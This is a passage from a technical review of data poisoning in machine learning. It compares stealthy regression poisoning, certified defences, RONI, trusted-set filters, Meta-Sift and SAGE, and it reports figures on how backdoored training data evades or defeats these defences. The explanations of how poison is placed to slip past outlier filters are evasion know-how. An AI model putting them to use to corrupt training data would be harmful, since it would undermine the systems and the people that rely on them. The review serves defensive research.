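where damage is the model's error on clean validation data and w is a number between 0 and 1. At w = 1 the attacker ignores detection, and at w = 0.1 stealth matters most. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues rescale the two quantities so that neither swamps the other.

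To measure the risk of detection, they draw two lines parallel to the regression line learned from clean data, one standard deviation of the clean errors above and below it. The risk is the product of the poison's squared errors from these two lines. For a single point that is e standard deviations from the clean line, it is proportional to (e² − 1)², which is 0 at e = 1, 1 at e = 0 and 64 at e = 3. The attack therefore tends to place points about one standard deviation from the line, far enough to shift the model but well within the normal scatter. If the clean errors follow a bell curve, about a third of the clean points lie further out, and a defence that deletes the points with the largest errors will remove many of these clean points before the poison.

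The attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence, and designs the poison against an unprotected model. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues then tested the same poison against TRIM, Sever and Huber regression, which limits the influence of large errors. They used four datasets with 253 to 9,868 training points, and poison made up 0% to 45% of the training data.

At w = 0.1, most of the defences made the model's predictions worse than no defence. Even at w = 1, some helped only when poison made up less than about 15% of the data. The same attack worked on small neural networks, where the defences generally did worse. Smaller values of w made the attack stealthier but led to less error in an unprotected model.

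The defences may have performed poorly partly because of their settings. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set those that need a rejection rate to discard 40% of the points, whatever the actual amount of poison. Müller and colleagues' results suggest that such a large overestimate would hurt TRIM when there is little poison. But a wrong estimate cannot be the whole explanation. In a synthetic example with one feature, TRIM was given the exact number of poisoned points, and it worked at 20% poison but still began to fail at about 24%. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues believe that by then the poison had pulled the model so far that clean points had errors as large as those of the poisoned points.

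These failures mostly involve much more poison than the 1% to 3% in Sever's Enron tests. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider high fractions realistic for sensor data, because many devices share the same hardware and weaknesses. Their defence, BayesClean, fits a regression that also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Poison that conflicts with the clean data increases this uncertainty, and BayesClean adjusts its limits accordingly instead of deleting a fixed share of points. It was competitive with the other defences when there was little poison and outperformed most of them above 20% to 30%.

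## How later work assumes or supplies clean calibration data

A defender who knows that some examples are clean can calibrate a filter by computing its centroids and thresholds from those examples alone. The oracle filter is the ideal version of this. Real defenders would need a trusted set, meaning examples they believe the attacker has not touched.

### Whether the 2017 paper hid the assumption

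Steinhardt and colleagues are open about the oracle assumption. They call oracle filters "not implementable in practice" when first describing them, and they make clear in the introduction that the 7% and 10% certificates are for a filter that knows the true centroids. They analyse the filter fitted to poisoned data in a separate section and warn that it seems more vulnerable.

Their abstract is less clear. It describes MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish as resilient "even under a simple defense" and lists two assumptions, one about overfitting and one about outliers in the clean data, but does not mention known centroids. Someone who read only the abstract could conclude that any defender can get this protection by averaging the data they receive.

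U(θ) includes the loss on the clean points whatever the filter, so a defender who cannot identify those points cannot compute it. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore stress that the bounds are for assessing defences at the design stage. A developer can gain some confidence in a filter by testing it on well-known image datasets, but this does not guarantee how a deployed system will perform.

### How later papers describe the result

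When Müller and colleagues cite the IMDB failure, they describe the sphere filter as computing its centroids "in the poisoned data", but the filter in that attack used the true centroids. This mistake barely affects their argument, since a filter fitted to data with 3% poison would hardly do better. Treating a fitted filter as if it used true centroids would be a serious mistake, because a developer who relied on the 7% certificate for MNIST-1-7 could see an actual error of 40% at the same 30% poison.

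Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, say only that the 2017 learner "performs some data sanitization before training". They call the bound "data-dependent", meaning that its value depends on the dataset, but the 2017 paper uses that term for filters that the attacker can influence, so a reader could easily think that the main certificates cover such filters. They also object that the bound may be loose and that it limits the surrogate loss, not classification performance. The bound can be loose, but a bound on the hinge loss does limit the error rate.

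A third example is *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019), in which Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri assume that the defender builds the filter from a clean initialisation set that the attacker cannot corrupt. They say that this follows four earlier papers, including those of 2017 and 2018. In the 2017 paper, the assumption applies only to the oracle half. It does not apply to the 2018 paper, where Koh and colleagues fitted every filter to the poisoned data, or to the voting method of Cretu and colleagues, another of the four.

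### Rejecting examples that do harm

A defender can use trusted data to test how each new example affects a model. Nelson and colleagues proposed this in 2008 as a defence against their own dictionary attack and called it Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. The defender trains a spam filter with and without the candidate email, compares the two filters on test messages, and discards the email if it harms performance too much. Nelson and colleagues used 20 training messages and 50 test messages, and repeated the experiment five times. RONI greatly reduced the effect of the dictionary attack.

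Such a small training set helps RONI detect poison. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the clean points are at yx = 1 and the candidate is at yx = −b. With 20 clean points, a single candidate reverses the model if b is more than 20, so RONI rejects it. Poison with b below 20 survives, but it can reverse a model trained on the full dataset only if ε is above 5%. With 1,000 trusted training points, RONI would accept candidates with b up to 1,000, and a poison fraction just above 0.1% would be enough to reverse the model. However, an unusual but honest email can also have a large effect on a model trained on a small set.

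RONI tests candidates one at a time, so it can miss poison that does harm only in large numbers. In the same paper, Nelson and colleagues describe a focused attack that makes the spam filter block one particular future email. RONI can miss this attack too, because that email may have little in common with the 50 test messages.

Paudice and colleagues criticise RONI for the amount of computation it needs and say that it can overfit when there are few examples and many features. Testing each of 4,261 emails in the poisoned Enron data five times would take more than 21,000 training runs, although each would be small.

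### Distance to trusted examples

Paudice and colleagues filter by distance to trusted points, which does not require retraining. They tested this on linear classifiers against attacks that choose poison only to maximise the model's error, not to avoid detection. The poisoned points were obvious outliers, and removing them greatly reduced the damage, even when there were about as many features as training examples.

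Attacks that only flip labels did less damage to an undefended model but were much harder to detect, so they did more damage than the other attack once the filter was in place. Label flipping was the weaker attack in the 2017 experiments, but the results are consistent because Steinhardt and colleagues designed the stronger attack to pass the filter. Paudice and colleagues describe their work as a defence against attackers who "blindly optimize the learner's error", and it gives little evidence about attackers who plan for the filter.

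### A filter built from a clean initialisation set

Wang and colleagues studied what a defender gains if the attacker cannot change the filter. Their learner is a logistic regression model that adjusts its weights slightly after each example in a stream. The attacker knows the filter, can insert poison anywhere in the stream, and wants the final model to match a chosen target.

Each accepted example moves the weights in the direction of yx, so the attacker can push the weights only in directions for which the filter accepts some point. If the filter accepts every point near the origin, the attacker can push them in any direction, and a simple attack quickly reaches any target. For the sphere filter, this happens when the radius is larger than the distance from either centroid to the origin.

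In the earlier two-feature example, the centroids are at (2, 0) and (−2, 0). With a radius of 3, the sphere accepts a positive point at (−0.5, 0), which pushes the first weight down. With a radius of 1.5, the first coordinate is at least 0.5 for every accepted positive point and at most −0.5 for every accepted negative point. All accepted points, including poison, then push the first weight up, so if that weight starts at zero, no amount of poison can make it negative.

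The slab from that example, which requires positive points to have a first coordinate between 1 and 3, gives the same protection. But it doesn't restrict the second coordinate, so an attacker can still make the model put far too much weight on the second feature. The theorem of Wang and colleagues rules out particular target models but doesn't rule out all damage.

The first experiments tested the filters on four datasets, with an attacker trying to produce the reverse of the clean model. The slab filter was potentially the strongest, since it could block this target even with thresholds that kept 70% to 80% of the clean data. A limit on the length of each example was the weakest. In a second set of experiments, where 10% of the stream was poison and the attacker could not choose when to insert it, the slab again did best. Error was usually lowest when the filter kept 70% or 90% of the examples.

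The slab's high ranking depends on the clean initialisation set, which stops the attacker from rotating the slab. These results are therefore not a good reason for a defender without trusted data to choose it.

The results also depend on how hard the task is. Wang and colleagues prove this with two extreme cases. In both, the attacker adds one poisoned point for every ten clean ones, and the filter only limits the length of each example.

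- If there is one feature and its sign gives the label, the attacker cannot cause errors on more than 10% of the clean examples.
- If there are 10,000 features and each clean example contains information about only one of them, the attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples.

In the second case the model learns slowly from clean data, and the attacker can undo its progress faster than it learns. IMDB, the hardest of the four real tasks, also had the highest error.

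### How many trusted examples a filter needs

A filter built only from trusted examples is fixed, so a developer can use its centroids directly in U(θ). The certificate then covers the actual filter, even if its centroids are slightly wrong. But a small trusted set can produce a poor filter even without an attack.

Suppose clean points have a standard deviation of 1 unit in every direction and the true centroids are 4 units apart. With d features, the average of m trusted points is typically √(d/m) units from the true centroid. The line between the estimated centroids sets the direction of the slab, and the table shows how far this random error typically turns that line.

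| Trusted examples per class | 100 features | 10,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19° | 74° |
| 1,000 | 6° | 48° |
| 10,000 | 2° | 19° |

With 10,000 features and 100 trusted examples per class, the slab points in an almost random direction. Real features differ in variance and depend on one another, so real datasets may need fewer trusted examples. Even so, a few hundred trusted emails are unlikely to be enough to estimate the slab's direction accurately when each email is represented by 5,166 word counts.

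Trusted examples also have to cover the rare kinds of clean data. If a mailing list accounts for 0.5% of legitimate mail, a random trusted set of 100 legitimate emails has a 61% chance of containing none of its messages. A filter based on distance to trusted points may then remove all of the list's messages. With 1,000 trusted emails, the chance falls below 1%.

The trusted set must also be clean. No filter has checked it, so nothing limits how extreme a wrongly included point can be. If one of 100 trusted examples lies 1,000 units from the rest, it moves their average by about 10 units.

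### What happens when the trusted set is contaminated

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) measured how much harm such mistakes do. They tested five neural-network defences that rely on trusted examples. Four deal with backdoor attacks, which the 2017 certificate does not cover. These attacks teach a model to misbehave when an input contains a hidden pattern called a trigger. The fifth, MW-Net, deals with random wrong labels, which are closer to the 2017 setting.

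| Defence and measure | Poison in the trusted set | Result with a clean trusted set | Result with a contaminated one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: share of poison found | 1 of 100 | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD: score for recognising backdoored models | 10 of 1,000 | 99.9% | 62.8% |
| I-BAU: success rate of the backdoor | 8 of 1,000 | 12.6% | 81.8% |
| Neural Cleanse: success rate of the backdoor | 30 of 1,000 | 18.8% | 62.7% |
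| MW-Net: model accuracy | 20 of 100 | 91.2% | 81.8% |

One bad image made the frequency detector far worse than random guessing, which would score 50% on the first two measures. MW-Net was much less sensitive. Even with 20 wrong labels among its 100 trusted examples, it was more accurate than an undefended model, which reached 70%.

### Selecting clean examples from poisoned data

If every source is untrusted, the defender has to find clean examples inside the poisoned dataset. This is easier than removing all the poison, because the defender needs only a small clean subset. Zeng and colleagues tested five automated methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each method selected the 100 images in each class that looked most likely to be clean.

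One method computed each class's mean from the poisoned data and chose the images closest to it, using the sphere filter's score to select images rather than remove them. When the attacker had flipped labels, 92% of the images chosen in the attacked class were clean, compared with 83% for a random choice. The method matched random choice, at 90%, for two attacks that changed images but not labels. It did slightly worse than random choice for a standard backdoor attack, at 63% compared with 67%.

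A more elaborate method reconstructed a typical image of each class from a trained model. Against one of these attacks, all 100 images it chose as clean in the attacked class were poisoned. No method was accurate enough across the attacks to supply the defences in the table above with clean data.

People did better on some attacks. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies and gave each 1,000 images, 10% of them poisoned. The inspectors caught about 92% of the images with flipped labels and 89% of those with both image and label changed. But they missed over 86% of the poisoned images when only the image had changed, which is close to guessing. They also rejected about 9% of the clean images.

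On these figures, a set with 100 flipped labels would still contain about eight of them after inspection, or 1% of the images kept. If the attacker had changed only the images, poison would make up about 9.5% of what remained, barely less than before. The attacker in the 2017 setting chooses both the contents and the labels, so inspectors might catch most of the poison in photographs, but the study did not include text.

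Zeng and colleagues then proposed Meta-Sift, which tries to divide the data so that a model trained on one part has a high loss on the other. The reasoning is that poison differs from clean data, so a model trained mostly on clean examples should predict the poison badly. Trying every division is impossible, so Meta-Sift trains a small network to give each example a weight, repeats the process several times, and keeps the examples with the highest combined weights. Zeng and colleagues report that, under a wide range of attacks, every selected example was clean.

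This success does not make Meta-Sift a good filter for the whole dataset. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) used Meta-Sift's ranking to delete the 1,000 most suspicious of 50,000 images, which removed at most about 105 of the 500 poisoned images on average. The most clearly clean images can be free of poison even if most of the poisoned images are among the ordinary ones.

### A certificate for attackers who adapt

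In the 2017 game, the attacker submits all the poison before training starts. When a model learns continuously from users, the attacker can watch how it changes and choose each new point accordingly. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) derived a certificate for this case.

At each step, the next example is poisoned with a fixed probability ε, which here means the share of the whole stream. The attacker sees the current parameters θ and chooses any point z from an admissible set A. The learner then updates θ to θ′. For any function λ of the parameters, the long-run average loss is at most

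max over θ and z ∈ A of [ ℓ(θ) + E λ(θ′) − λ(θ) ]

where E is the average over whether the next point is poisoned and which clean point arrives otherwise. The bound holds because λ cannot keep rising forever once the process has settled down. Its average change per step is zero, so adding that change to the loss leaves the long-run average the same, and an average cannot exceed the maximum. As with U(θ), a poor choice of λ gives a loose bound but not an invalid one.

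For a simple example (not from Bose and colleagues), suppose a learner tracks the mean of a stream with the update θ′ = θ + η(z − θ). Clean points average 0, poison points can be at most r, and the loss is θ, the distance the attacker has pushed the estimate. If λ(θ) = θ/η, the expected change in λ at each step is εz − θ, where z is now the poison point. Adding the loss θ leaves εz, which is at most εr. If 5% of the points are poisoned (ε = 0.05), no attack strategy can keep the estimate more than 0.05r from the true mean on average.

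This assumes that the admissible set stays around the true mean. Bose and colleagues make the same assumption in their theorem on mean estimation, which requires poison to lie within a fixed distance of the true mean. For classification, they require only that every example have norm at most 1, which a defender can check without knowing any centroid. They mention that A can represent an attacker's attempts to evade an outlier filter, but the learner does not refit that filter as the data arrive.

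The argument also works for a filter that moves. In the same example, suppose the filter accepts points up to r above the current estimate, so that z can be as large as θ + r. With λ(θ) = θ/((1 − ε)η), the expression in brackets is at most εr/(1 − ε), or 0.053r at ε = 5%. Kloft and Laskov found the same limit for a moving centroid. Both calculations assume that the filter never rejects clean points. Extending the argument to a slab, a trained classifier and thresholds fitted to the data would be much harder.

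The certificate also requires the distribution of clean data, which an online learner rarely knows in advance. Bose and colleagues suggest tuning the learner on similar problems. For example, they chose the learning rate and regularisation for telling 1s from 7s by using other pairs of digits, such as 4s and 9s. This is close to how Steinhardt and colleagues intended certificates to be used at the design stage. Steinhardt and colleagues computed certificates for 1% to 5% poison, and the attacks they tried always caused less loss than the certified bound.

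Their summary of earlier work also leaves out the 2017 conditions. They credit Steinhardt and colleagues with "certificates for linear models trained with gradient descent" but mention neither the filter nor the true centroids.

### Using verified poison

SAGE, a method from Han and colleagues, reduces the number of trusted examples needed by also using confirmed poison. On CIFAR-10 it needs 22 verified images, of which 20 are clean (two from each class) and two are poisoned. The other defences they list use between 100 and 10,000 clean examples.

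SAGE measures how similar two images are using a neural network trained on a separate set of photographs. For each training image, SAGE gives each of the 22 verified images a weight that rises with its similarity to that training image. If the poisoned examples among the 22 receive at least half of the total weight, SAGE deletes the training image.

Han and colleagues tested SAGE mainly on attacks that make a model misclassify one chosen image. On CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average and reduced the attacks' success rate to 5% or less. It deleted up to 2% of the training set, and 35% to 51% of the deleted images were clean. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger dataset, it found only about half of the poison, but the attack's success rate still fell from 30% to 10%.

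How evenly the clean examples covered the classes mattered more than how many there were. SAGE wrongly deleted about 180 to 220 images when the verified clean images came equally from all classes, and about 1,500 to 2,200 when Han and colleagues picked them at random without balancing the classes.

The figure of 22 understates the work, because someone has to find the two poisoned images first. With 500 poisoned images among 50,000, a random search would take about 200 inspections on average. Professional inspectors usually miss images of this kind, so each inspection would have to be thorough. The search would be shorter if the defender already suspected a particular class.

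SAGE also relies on the attacker not knowing which images the defender will verify. Han and colleagues make "no claim" about an attacker who does know. SAGE therefore assumes a weaker attacker than the 2017 threat model does, but this need not break Kerckhoffs's rule, which allows a secret key as long as the design can be public. If the defender picks the images at random after the poison has arrived, that choice is something like a key. The protection would be lost if the attacker could predict the choice or learn it before submitting more poison.

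Han and colleagues did not test what happens if a poisoned image is among the verified clean ones. They note that an attacker could make the poisoned images less similar to each other, so that a defender learns little about the rest from two confirmed examples. They expect this to make each poisoned image less effective. By the earlier merging argument, however, an attacker can sometimes spread out poison against an SVM without weakening the attack.
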